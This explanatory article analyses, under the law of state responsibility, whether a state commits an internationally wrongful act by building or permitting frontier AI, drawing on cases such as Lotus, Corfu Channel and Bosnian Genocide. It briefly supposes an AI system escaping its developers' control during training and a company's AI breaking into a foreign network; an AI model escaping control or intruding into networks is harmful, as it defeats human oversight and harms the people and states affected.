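# Whether building a frontier AI system could be an internationally wrongful act

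## What makes a state's conduct internationally wrongful?

An internationally wrongful act is conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches an international obligation binding on that state. The term belongs to the law of state responsibility, the branch of international law that governs the consequences of such breaches. Both minor and grave breaches count, so a state commits an internationally wrongful act whether it fails to pass a law it promised by treaty to pass or invades its neighbor. Whether a state could commit one by building a very capable AI system, or by letting companies on its territory build such a system, is a newer question. It is hard mainly because no treaty prohibits such work.

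A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, so last year's frontier system may not be one today. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. As of October 2026, several companies operate frontier systems, and how close any developer might be to superintelligence is disputed. According to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, researchers, industry figures and politicians were arguing that September over whether the next generation of systems could escape human control. Some of them warned of human extinction, while others thought the panic was exaggerated and a distraction from discriminatory algorithms and deepfakes. Because nobody has publicly demonstrated a superintelligence, a legal claim made today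 has to concern the pursuit of one, meaning the work now under way at the frontier. The claim also has to name a home state, which is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the developer works.

### Attribution and breach

The rules for deciding such a claim are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), usually known as the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. Its guide to the project lists a first report in 1956 and a last one in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty. According to Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 and left open whether to take further action. The Articles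 matter because states and courts accept much of their content as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Under Article 2, a state's conduct is internationally wrongful when it is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of the state's international obligations. The conduct may be an action or an omission. In its 1980 ruling on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, first asked how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

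Attribution and breach limit a state's responsibility in different ways. A state is a legal person that can act only through human beings, so the law needs a test for whose conduct counts as the state's. Without one, every government would answer for whatever anyone did within its borders. The requirement of breach keeps governments from having to answer for any official act that another government dislikes, including a great deal of ordinary policy that costs foreigners money. Attribution is rarely in doubt for a ministry or an army, but it often is for a private company, and private companies build most frontier AI.

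Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful, regardless of the state's own law. In the *Wimbledon* case, Germany refused to let a ship through the Kiel Canal and argued that its neutrality orders forbade the passage. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that such orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. So if a training run complies with every law of the developer's home state, that is no defense to an international claim. Conversely, a government does not wrong another state merely by ignoring its own AI statute.

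### Why the Articles contain no rule about AI, or about anything else

International lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set out what a state must or must not do. Secondary rules determine when a state has breached a primary rule, which state is responsible, and what consequences follow. The Articles on State Responsibility contain only secondary rules, so they cover matters such as complicity, defenses and reparation but do not list the acts that are prohibited.

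The drafters deliberately avoided defining states' obligations. The International Law Commission's early reports had dealt with the treatment of foreigners and their property, which meant arguing about the content of particular duties. Roberto Ago, who took over the project in the 1960s, dropped that approach because he saw defining an obligation as separate from deciding whether a state had violated it. The Commission added that codifying the primary rules, which set out what states must do, would have meant restating most of international law.

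The Articles do not mention AI, but they do not mention river pollution either, so the omission is not evidence for or against wrongfulness. A home state acts wrongfully by permitting frontier AI development only if it breaches a primary rule found outside the Articles, so anyone who denies wrongfulness has to show that none of the available rules applies.

Whether a wrongful act requires damage depends on the primary rule, meaning the rule that sets out the state's obligation. The International Law Commission therefore rejected damage as a general requirement. It gives the example of a treaty under which states undertake to enact a uniform law. A party that does not enact the law is in breach, and no other party needs to show a loss. A state breaches some other obligations only when a further event occurs. If a primary rule forbade training a certain kind of AI system, a state would breach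 it during training, even if nobody was harmed. If the only applicable rule concerned harm to other states, one would first have to determine whether a breach requires that the harm has already happened.

A state can commit an internationally wrongful act without intending harm. Some primary rules do make intention part of the breach. Genocide, for instance, requires an intent to destroy a group. Where the primary rule has no such element, only the state's conduct counts, so a government's sincere hope that its AI program would cure diseases has no bearing on whether it breached the rule.

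Omissions matter here because the most likely charge against a home state is that it failed to act. The International Law Commission saw no difference in principle between acts and omissions, and observed that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters. The Court did not have to find that Albania had laid them, because it was enough that Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and did nothing to warn other states. The Tehran case also involved an omission, since the Iranian authorities had failed to take steps that the situation plainly called for. Still, an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. Albania had a duty to warn, but whether a home state has a duty to restrain an AI developer is in dispute, and *Corfu Channel* does not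 settle that question by showing that inaction can be unlawful.

### Where obligations come from, and what "absent a treaty" means

The sources of international law are usually taken from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The International Court of Justice (2019) described three of them as primary, namely treaties, international custom, and the general principles of law that national legal systems recognize. Customary international law is unwritten law that forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Article 38, reproduced in UC Law SF's *International Law Research Guide*, adds judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars as "subsidiary means" for determining what the rules are. This ranking matters for AI because scholars have written far more about it than states have agreed. An article that argues for a duty to restrain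 developers is at best evidence of law, since scholarship doesn't create law.

Under Article 12, the origin of an obligation makes no difference to whether a state has breached it. International law applies the same rules of responsibility to broken treaties and other wrongs, whereas many national systems separate contract from tort. In the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, the tribunal said that a state is responsible for violating "any obligation, of whatever origin". The International Law Commission also noted that a state can bind itself by a unilateral act, as France did when it undertook to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In principle, a government could bind itself to a limit on AI training in the same way, if it made the promise publicly and meant it to be legally binding. Ordinary political statements about "responsible AI" fall well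 short of such a promise.

That leaves treaties. In this debate, "absent a treaty" means that no treaty in force prohibits or limits the development of AI as such. The definition has to be this narrow because an AI treaty has already been signed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by June 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. Portfolio reported that only the European Union had ratified it as of September 2026.

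Signing the AI convention has some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory should refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and the AI convention's signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom. But the convention's purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Treating that as a ban on building capable systems would be an ambitious reading, even once the convention is in force.

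Even without a treaty on AI, AI developers and their home states operate under existing treaties. The UN Charter has nearly universal membership, and its obligations prevail over conflicting ones in other agreements. The two human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, bind the many states that joined them. None of these texts mentions AI, but a treaty can apply to conduct it doesn't mention. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States argued that a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce with Iran could not cover the use of armed force. The International Court of Justice disagreed in 1996, holding that an action incompatible with the treaty's obligations is unlawful "regardless of the means by which it is brought about". By the same reasoning, a general treaty can cover conduct involving AI if that conduct conflicts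 with something the treaty requires. Most of the difficulty lies in establishing such a conflict.

### One laboratory, two projects

Suppose a government runs a laboratory that sets out to engineer a pathogen as a weapon. The country is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since March 1975 and has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The scientists are state employees doing state work, so their conduct is the state's. The parties have undertaken never to develop such weapons, so the conduct is a breach. Both conditions of Article 2 are therefore met before anyone uses the pathogen.

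If the government closed that program and had the same department train a large AI model instead, the department's conduct would still be attributable to the state. But no treaty in force commits states never to develop an AI model of any size or capability. Unless some other primary rule applied, there would be no breach and therefore no internationally wrongful act.

The result doesn't depend on which project is more dangerous. Suppose every expert agreed that the model posed the greater threat to the rest of the world. The pathogen would still be the clear wrong and the model the open question. People often argue straight from the size of a risk to the illegality of running it, and the secondary rules give no support to that step. The gravity of a breach can affect its consequences, but there has to be a breach first. (Some primary rules do make risk relevant to what a state must do. That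 is an argument about those rules.)

If the laboratory in the example were in one of the few countries outside the Convention, the treaty prohibition would not cover the pathogen either, and a complaint would have to rest on custom, because Article 2 requires an obligation that binds the state in question. If a private company does the work, its conduct may well not be attributable to the state. A government that ignored private work on the pathogen would still be in breach through its own omission, since parties to the Convention must also prevent such work on their territory. No treaty places a matching duty on the home state of an AI company, so the legality of permitting private AI development depends mostly on whether some more general rule does.

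A government does not avoid responsibility because its model is still under development. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that a state can incur responsibility before it deploys a military AI system if it fails to ensure that the developers comply with the state's international obligations. She thinks much of her analysis also applies to AI outside the military. But her argument presupposes obligations for the developers to comply with, and these are much more plentiful for weapons and armed conflict than for a civilian chatbot. Under Article 13, the obligation must also be in force for the state when the conduct takes place. A treaty that banned the training of superintelligence from 2030 would not make a 2026 training run wrongful.

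### What turns on the answer

A home state whose conduct is internationally wrongful takes on new duties at once, even if no one brings a claim. It must stop the conduct if it is continuing and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not repeat it. It must also make full reparation for any injury it has caused. For AI, the duty to stop probably has the most practical force, because reparation comes after the injury and would be of little use after the sort of catastrophe that worries people who raise the question. Cessation also favors a complaining state because, as the International Law Commission pointed out, it is not subject to limits of proportionality, unlike restitution (putting things back as they were). A government could not justify continuing an unlawful training program by arguing that a halt would cost its industry too much.

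Under the Articles, these duties arise only from a wrongful act. A state may sometimes have to pay for harm that its lawful activities cause, but that duty would also have to come from a primary rule.

Whether an act is wrongful also affects how other governments may respond. A state injured by a wrongful act may, under certain conditions, take countermeasures to make the wrongdoer comply. These are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation owed to the wrongdoer. A government has no such right merely because its neighbor's AI program frightens it. If it suspended a treaty obligation anyway, without any other legal justification, it would itself commit an internationally wrongful act.

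## Is a private laboratory's work the act of its state?

A government that wants to take countermeasures over a foreign AI program has to identify something the foreign state did. If a private company trained the model, the government needs a rule that attributes the company's conduct to the state. Private conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the people or companies involved are its nationals or work on its territory. Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility set out when conduct is attributable to a state, and the International Law Commission intended the list to be exhaustive. A state is not responsible for conduct outside these rules unless it has given a special undertaking or guarantee.

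Four of the rules might matter for AI companies: Article 4 on state organs, Article 5 on bodies with delegated governmental powers, Article 8 on conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls, and Article 11 on conduct that a state adopts as its own. Some of the others have little to do with AI companies, such as the rule for rebels who become the government.

### Organs and delegated powers

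Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Organs include legislatures, courts, ministries, armies, and regional and local authorities. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute a German national, Walter LaGrand, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) said that Arizona's governor had to comply with the international undertakings of the United States. Similarly, if California's legislature passes or rejects an AI law, international law treats that as conduct of the United States, however the US Constitution divides power between the federal and state governments. An organ's commercial activity counts too, so Article 4 would still apply to a ministry that trained a model and sold subscriptions to it.

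An AI company is not normally an organ of the state under its home state's law. International law may still treat it as one, since a state could otherwise escape responsibility by moving its work into a nominally private body. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, Bosnia and Herzegovina sought to hold Serbia responsible for crimes including the massacre by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in July 1995. The ICJ (2007) accepted that a body could be equated with an organ if it was completely dependent on the state. It found that the Bosnian Serb authorities and their army were not completely dependent on Serbia, although they could not have carried out their most significant operations without Belgrade's support. Disagreements over strategy showed that the Bosnian Serb leaders had some real independence.

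By that standard, a company that raises money from private investors and sets its own release dates is far from being an organ of the state. A shell company would be different if the government supplied all its money and staff and made all its decisions.

Article 5 covers a body outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while the body is using that authority. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The company's policing is conduct of the state, but its ticket sales are not. An AI company might come under Article 5 if a statute gave it the power to decide visa applications, but training a model for general sale is more like selling tickets. A licensing system for large training runs would not change this, because Article 5 requires the law to authorize the conduct as an exercise of public authority,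 not just permit it under general regulation.

Where Article 4 or 5 does apply, the state is responsible under Article 7 even for official conduct that exceeds the body's authority or goes against its instructions. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, relied on that rule in March 2026 when he argued that states remain responsible for AI cyber tools even if many engineers and contractors helped to build them. His argument concerns tools that states themselves develop, acquire or deploy, so it does not extend to a private laboratory that trains a model for its own customers.

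### How much control is enough?

Article 8 applies when a person or group acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. Any one of the three is enough, and the activity doesn't have to be governmental. Courts have disagreed mainly about control.

*Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government. The ICJ held that American "heavy subsidies and other support" did not make everything the contras did American conduct. To hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations of human rights and humanitarian law, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred, and the contras' dependence on American support did not prove this. The United States was still responsible for its own support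 for the contras.

The appeals chamber of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić. To decide whether the armed conflict in Bosnia was international, it asked whether Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb forces. For overall control, a state must help plan and supervise military operations as well as provide money and equipment, but it need not control each operation.

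In its 2007 judgment the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility. It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, which was the question before the tribunal. But the Court thought that using it for attribution stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". A state is responsible only for its own conduct, so a claimant has to show that the state gave instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the alleged violations took place.

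The Court's Vice-President, Al-Khasawneh, dissented (ICJ, 2007). He preferred the overall control test for cases in which a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes. He also thought the Court should have required Serbia to produce unedited papers of its Supreme Defence Council. Anyone trying to prove that a government controls an AI project would have a similar problem getting evidence, because the contracts may be classified and the instructions may never be public.

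Bosnia had also argued that genocide calls for a broader test because it can consist of many acts spread over time and territory. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless there is a clearly expressed special rule. That holding is a serious obstacle to arguing that a weak link to the state should be enough for superintelligence because it is so dangerous. The danger of an AI system probably doesn't loosen the test if the gravity of genocide doesn't.

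### Contracts, subsidies and computing power

None of these cases concerned a technology company. The nearest equivalent to a military operation is probably a particular training run or release, so a claimant would have to show that the government instructed or controlled it. Most known ties between governments and AI companies in 2025 and 2026 do not meet this standard.

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the department told a company to build a particular military prototype, that work may well be attributable to the United States under Article 8. Training the company's next general-purpose model, which it would have done for its other customers anyway, is separate conduct. A government that only buys access to a finished model hasn't directed its training.

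Subsidies are an even weaker basis for attributing a laboratory's conduct to the state. The contras depended heavily on American money, but that was not enough to make their conduct attributable to the United States, so a tax break for a data center is unlikely to make a training run an act of the state. The International Law Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises governmental authority or the government uses its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. It cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company's seizure of property was not attributable to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. A government that owned half of an AI laboratory would therefore not be responsible for a training run merely as a shareholder, but it might be if it used its votes to order one.

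Public computing programs mix the state's work with private work. An executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, under which the US Energy Department is to build an AI platform for scientific research on its national laboratories' supercomputers. The department's conduct is attributable to the United States under Article 4. A company that supplies a model to the program, or gets time on the machines for its own research, does not become part of the department by doing so.

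Chinese state guidance is harder to classify. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption across the economy, and officials can also steer companies less publicly. The International Law Commission mentioned a similar practice, "administrative guidance" to private firms, in a footnote citing a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors. Issuing such guidance is clearly an act of the state. Whether the company's response is also the state's conduct depends on Article 8. A plan that urges a whole industry to adopt AI doesn't determine who trains which model. An order to a named company to train a specified model would be an instruction, and the training would be attributable to China even if the company were entirely private. Much official pressure probably falls between the two, and outsiders can rarely tell how much choice the company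 had.

If a government hired a laboratory to build superintelligence, approved each training run and could stop any of them, it would have effective control, and the runs would be its own acts. If officials only paid for the project, helped to plan it and supervised it in general terms, the state might have overall control but not effective control, and attribution would depend on which test a court applied. Under the ICJ's test, the claim would fail unless the claimant could also prove that the state gave specific instructions.

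The difference between instructions and control also matters when the laboratory disobeys. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution then depends on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control, the conduct is attributable to it even when the contractor ignored particular instructions. So a government that ran the project day to day would probably be responsible for the laboratory's secret misuse of a model during development, while one that only commissioned the model might not be.

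### Endorsing an AI race

Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes the state's if and to the extent that the state later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. In the leading example, the Tehran embassy case, the ICJ treated the militants' initial attack in November 1979 as private conduct, so Iran was at first responsible only for its own omissions. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The Court held that this approval and the decision to prolong the situation made the continuing occupation and detention acts of the Iranian state.

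Under Article 11, a state adopts private conduct only if it identifies the conduct and clearly makes it its own. The International Law Commission distinguished adoption from support because governments often approve of private conduct without assuming responsibility for it. Governments have endorsed AI development, as the White House did in its July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race*, but praise for a national industry does not meet the Article 11 test.

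A closer parallel to the Tehran case would be one where a company's AI system broke into a foreign network and its home state then announced that the intrusion would continue until the victim made concessions. A government could also adopt a company's training run by declaring it a state project and deciding to continue it.

The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 comes nowhere near this. President Trump signed it with executives of six technology companies, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump's signature is an act of the United States. Commitments of that kind do not give the companies governmental powers or order them to train anything, nor do they turn the companies' models into a government project. (Whether the accord is evidence of what states believe the law requires is a separate question.)

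### The state's own failure to regulate

A claimant doesn't need to attribute the company's conduct to the state if the complaint is about the government's inaction. Legislatures and regulators are organs of the state, so their failure to act is the state's conduct. This basis for state responsibility is old. In 1923, gunmen on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the Greek–Albanian border. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminal to justice. On that reasoning, Greece could be responsible only for its own neglect, not for the murders themselves.

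The *Bosnian Genocide* case shows how much the outcome can depend on the choice of complaint. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide through its organs or through others whose acts engaged its responsibility. They found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The Court could make the second finding because parties to the Genocide Convention have expressly undertaken to prevent genocide. It did not award compensation for that breach because it considered its declaration that Serbia had breached the obligation to be appropriate satisfaction.

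Boutin applies the same distinction to private AI developers. In her view, a state is not directly responsible for what they do, but may be responsible if it fails to ensure that private actors within its jurisdiction respect international law. She relies largely on human rights law, which requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people from abuse by private parties. She also rejects the excuse that AI companies are too international to regulate, since a state's duty concerns the actors within its own jurisdiction.

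If a claimant argues that a state failed to regulate a laboratory, the evidence would concern what the government knew about the danger and what it could have done. The claimant would not need to find secret instructions from the government to the laboratory. But the claimant would still have to prove that the state had a duty to regulate, and governments leave many activities unregulated without wronging any other state.

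### Attribution without a prohibition

The table shows the four possible combinations for training an AI model. "Forbidden" means that a rule binding on the state forbids the state from training the model.

| | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable to the state | A government trains a model that a treaty in force for it bans. This is a wrongful act. | A government trains the same model when no rule forbids it. There is no wrongful act. |
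| Not attributable to the state | A treaty bars governments from training the model, and an independent company trains it. The training is not a wrongful act of the state. | An independent company trains the model when no rule forbids it. The training is not a wrongful act of the state. |

If the treaty in the lower left cell also required governments to stop private companies from training the model, the home state could breach it by failing to stop the company, but the company's training would still not be the state's act.

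A government department that trains a large model falls in the upper right cell. The International Law Commission is explicit that attributing conduct to a state does not, as such, determine whether the conduct is legal. If the United States nationalized every AI laboratory on its territory, the laboratories' later training runs would become acts of the United States, but none would become wrongful for that reason. Similarly, under Article 11, a state does not commit a wrong by adopting conduct that is compatible with its own obligations.

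A claimant could therefore win every argument about contracts and control and still lose the case if no rule forbids the training or requires the home state to restrain the company.

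## Is building dangerous technology lawful unless a rule forbids it?

Suppose a claimant searches treaties and custom and finds no rule about training AI models. The claim against the developer's home state fails if states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. It could still succeed if states may do only what international law authorizes, because no rule authorizes such training either. Most international lawyers start from the first view, and they usually cite the 1927 Lotus judgment, which concerned a collision at sea.

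### The *Lotus*

On 2 August 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* struck the Turkish steamship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch, for manslaughter. A 1923 convention between France and Turkey required questions of jurisdiction to be decided by the "principles of international law", so the two countries asked the Permanent Court whether Turkey had violated those principles. France argued that Turkey needed a title to jurisdiction that international law recognized. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as doing so did not conflict with a principle of international law.

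The Permanent Court of International Justice agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own free will, expressed in treaties or in generally accepted usage. It concluded, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." The twelve judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided the case.

Lawyers have drawn from this the *Lotus* principle, that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and they still argue about it. The Japanese article *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）* (和仁, 2026) sets out to re-examine both the judgment and the principle.

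The Lotus judgment is narrower than the slogan that states may do whatever no rule forbids. The dispute was over which country's courts could try a ship's officer, not whether a state may run an activity that endangers its neighbors. The Court also said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule allows it. Training a model in a data center at home does not require that kind of permission. The Court added that it would have had to look for a prohibition even on France's view of the law, because that view itself depended on a custom that restricted states, so it could have decided the case without its most famous sentence.

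Judge Loder, one of the dissenters, didn't think every limit on a state had to come from treaty or custom. He wrote that a state's criminal law cannot apply to what foreigners do abroad, and that this was "not a custom" but a logical consequence of the independence of states. Someone who reasoned like Loder could argue that a duty not to risk other states' survival also follows from their independence, regardless of state practice. Loder made no such argument, and his method lost by one vote. States later reversed the result in *Lotus* for collisions, but they did so by treaty, which is consistent with the majority's view that limits on states come from treaty or custom.

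### From armaments to nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice took the same starting point in the contras case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had complained that Nicaragua was arming itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent. The Court would not consider whether the build-up was excessive, saying that no rule limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments except rules the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise".

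That passage helps a home state. If a government can buy as many tanks as it likes without wronging its neighbors, it is hard to see why letting a company buy computer chips would wrong them. But the words "or otherwise" leave room for limits set by custom, and the passage is about how much weaponry a state may have, so it doesn't cover what happens when the weaponry harms someone.

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is permitted under international law in any circumstance. Some governments, citing *Lotus* and the armaments passage, objected that the word "permitted" suggested they needed authorization. Others replied that *Lotus* was irrelevant and that the armaments passage concerned possession, not use.

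The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to settle whether states may do whatever international law does not forbid. The nuclear powers that took part had accepted, or had not disputed, that international law restricted what they could do, so the Court thought the burden of proof made no difference. People who cite the opinion as endorsing *Lotus* tend to leave this out.

Still, the Court then took an approach much like the one in *Lotus*. It found no rule that makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorization, and observed that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them, so it looked for a prohibition. Old treaties against poison and asphyxiating gas did not supply one, because the parties had never understood them to cover nuclear weapons. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons did not supply one either. The Court thought that treaties restricting the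 possession, deployment or testing of nuclear weapons might foreshadow a general ban on their use but did not amount to one.

Customary law contained no prohibition either. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years, but a practice becomes custom only if states believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. States disagreed deeply about whether non-use reflected such a belief. Each year a large majority of the General Assembly called for a convention banning use, while the nuclear powers and their allies held to deterrence, which presupposes that use could sometimes be lawful.

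According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges found by eleven votes to three that neither treaty nor custom contained a comprehensive and universal prohibition of the threat or use of nuclear weapons. They then split seven to seven on whether threatening or using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict. President Bedjaoui's casting vote decided that it would, but the Court said it could not definitively conclude whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake.

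Three of the seven judges who voted against that paragraph, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, were also the only three who had voted against the finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed. The tie therefore doesn't mean that half the judges thought nuclear weapons were generally lawful to use.

In 2017 states adopted a treaty that comprehensively prohibits nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but it binds only its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

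### From nuclear weapons to software

A home state can build a good argument on the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. The Court accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilization and the planet's entire ecosystem, yet it found no comprehensive ban on using them. The state can argue that if so much danger doesn't create a prohibition, the danger of civilian software research can hardly create one. It can add that researchers disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, whereas nobody at the Court doubted how destructive nuclear weapons are, and that AI has ordinary peaceful uses.

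The lack of a specific ban is a weaker argument for lawfulness when other rules may apply. The International Court of Justice found most uses of nuclear weapons unlawful under general principles that do not mention them, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Nuclear weapons lacked a specific ban because powerful states openly reserved a right to use them in self-defense, a claim a government would struggle to make for a commercial chatbot.

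Building and using are also harder to separate for AI. A warhead in a silo harms nobody until someone decides to fire it, but people who worry about losing control of an AI system think it might escape while its developers are still training or testing it, which would make development more like testing a weapon than owning one.

Two earlier works on AI reached conclusions that fit the home state's case. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*, concluded that any country was "more or less free" to develop dangerous emerging technologies, including AI, without practical safeguards. He proposed a new precautionary treaty under which a body of experts would help decide what was too risky. His detailed legal analysis covers bioengineering, because he thought it alone posed an immediate catastrophic risk. He treated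 AI as a future danger that international law left "essentially unregulated", so his article is better evidence that no AI treaty existed than that no general duty applied.

Castel and Castel (2016), in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, thought that states could agree to ban the creation of superintelligent machines but probably wouldn't, because powerful states would want the economic advantage and blocking research had proved futile in the past. They preferred that all UN members develop the technology together, as groups of countries had done with the International Space Station. They also proposed that an international authority license developers and that superintelligence be treated as the common heritage of mankind, the status that the law of the sea gives the deep seabed.

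These are proposals for new law. Castel and Castel are also too quick to call control futile, since they cite the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as precedents. Their fear that an engineer with a personal computer could secretly get around a ban is less persuasive for today's frontier systems, which developers train in very large data centers.

### When the law is silent

In 2008 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. The Court looked for a rule prohibiting it, found none, and answered in 2010, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law.

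Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but criticized its reasoning in a declaration. He thought the Court had been asked whether an act accorded with international law and had answered the narrower question of whether international law prohibited it. He called the *Lotus* approach behind this an "old, tired view". In his view, international law might be neutral or deliberately silent on some matters, and it might tolerate an act, so that the act was not illegal, without making it legal.

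Simma's objection is a good one, but it wouldn't win a case against a home state, because the claimant must still show a breach, and an act that is merely tolerated under the law is not one. The home state can, however, no longer claim a *right* to build frontier AI. It therefore cannot complain that other governments violate such a right when they press for limits, and negotiators who draft a treaty are filling a gap in the law rather than taking away an entitlement.

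General duties are a more serious problem for the home state. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this obligation on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay in preventing serious or irreversible harm. They do not claim that any rule bans AI by name.

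The view that general duties can restrict AI development is consistent with *Lotus*, even if it is wrong about what those duties require. *Lotus* requires a rule, but not one that mentions the technology. In *Oil Platforms*, for example, a commercial treaty could cover armed force. In *Corfu Channel*, the treaty that required warnings about mines applied only in wartime, so the judges relied on general principles instead. In the nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states. Under *Lotus*, a claimant who relies on such a duty must still show that it extends to AI development.

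Tzimas (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, argues on human rights grounds against the legitimacy of superintelligence itself. But legitimacy is a broader idea than legality, so a project can lack any good justification and still break no rule that binds the state.

### Governments that went to court

Australia and New Zealand came closest to getting a ruling that customary international law forbids a dangerous program. France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, and fallout reached both countries. A 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests, but France had not joined it. In May 1973 both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice. Australia asked the Court to declare further tests inconsistent with international law and to order France to stop. It argued that the fallout violated its sovereignty and that all states had a right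 to be free from atmospheric testing. New Zealand asked the Court to declare that tests causing fallout violated its rights.

In June 1973 the Court issued an interim order, by eight votes to six, that France avoid tests that deposited fallout on the applicants' territory while the cases were pending. It did not rule on whether the tests were lawful. France refused to take part in the proceedings and kept testing, then announced publicly that it would hold no more atmospheric tests after 1974. In December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that the announcements bound France and that the claims therefore no longer had any object.

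Four of the dissenters jointly objected that Australia had asked for a ruling on the law as well as an end to the tests. Judge Sture Petrén, who voted with the majority, did consider the underlying question and thought the law on atmospheric testing was still developing. Australia could measure the fallout on its soil. A government complaining today about a training run that has harmed nobody would have less evidence to offer, and the home state could probably end the case as France did, by making a binding promise to stop.

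In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. The Marshall Islands argued that the three states had breached an obligation to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, not that possessing nuclear weapons was unlawful. The United Kingdom had accepted that obligation in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan had not joined the treaty, so the claims against them depended on customary international law.

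In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. It held that the respondents could not have known that the Marshall Islands positively opposed their conduct. The votes on that point were nine to seven for India and Pakistan, and eight to eight for the United Kingdom, where the President's casting vote broke the tie. The Marshall Islands had criticized the nuclear powers at an international conference, but only in general terms. A government that might sue over an AI program would be wise to send the program's home state a specific legal protest first.

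The Court never reached the merits in either case, so neither is a precedent for the lawfulness of a dangerous program. But they show how many ways a claim can fail before a judge considers whether the program was lawful.

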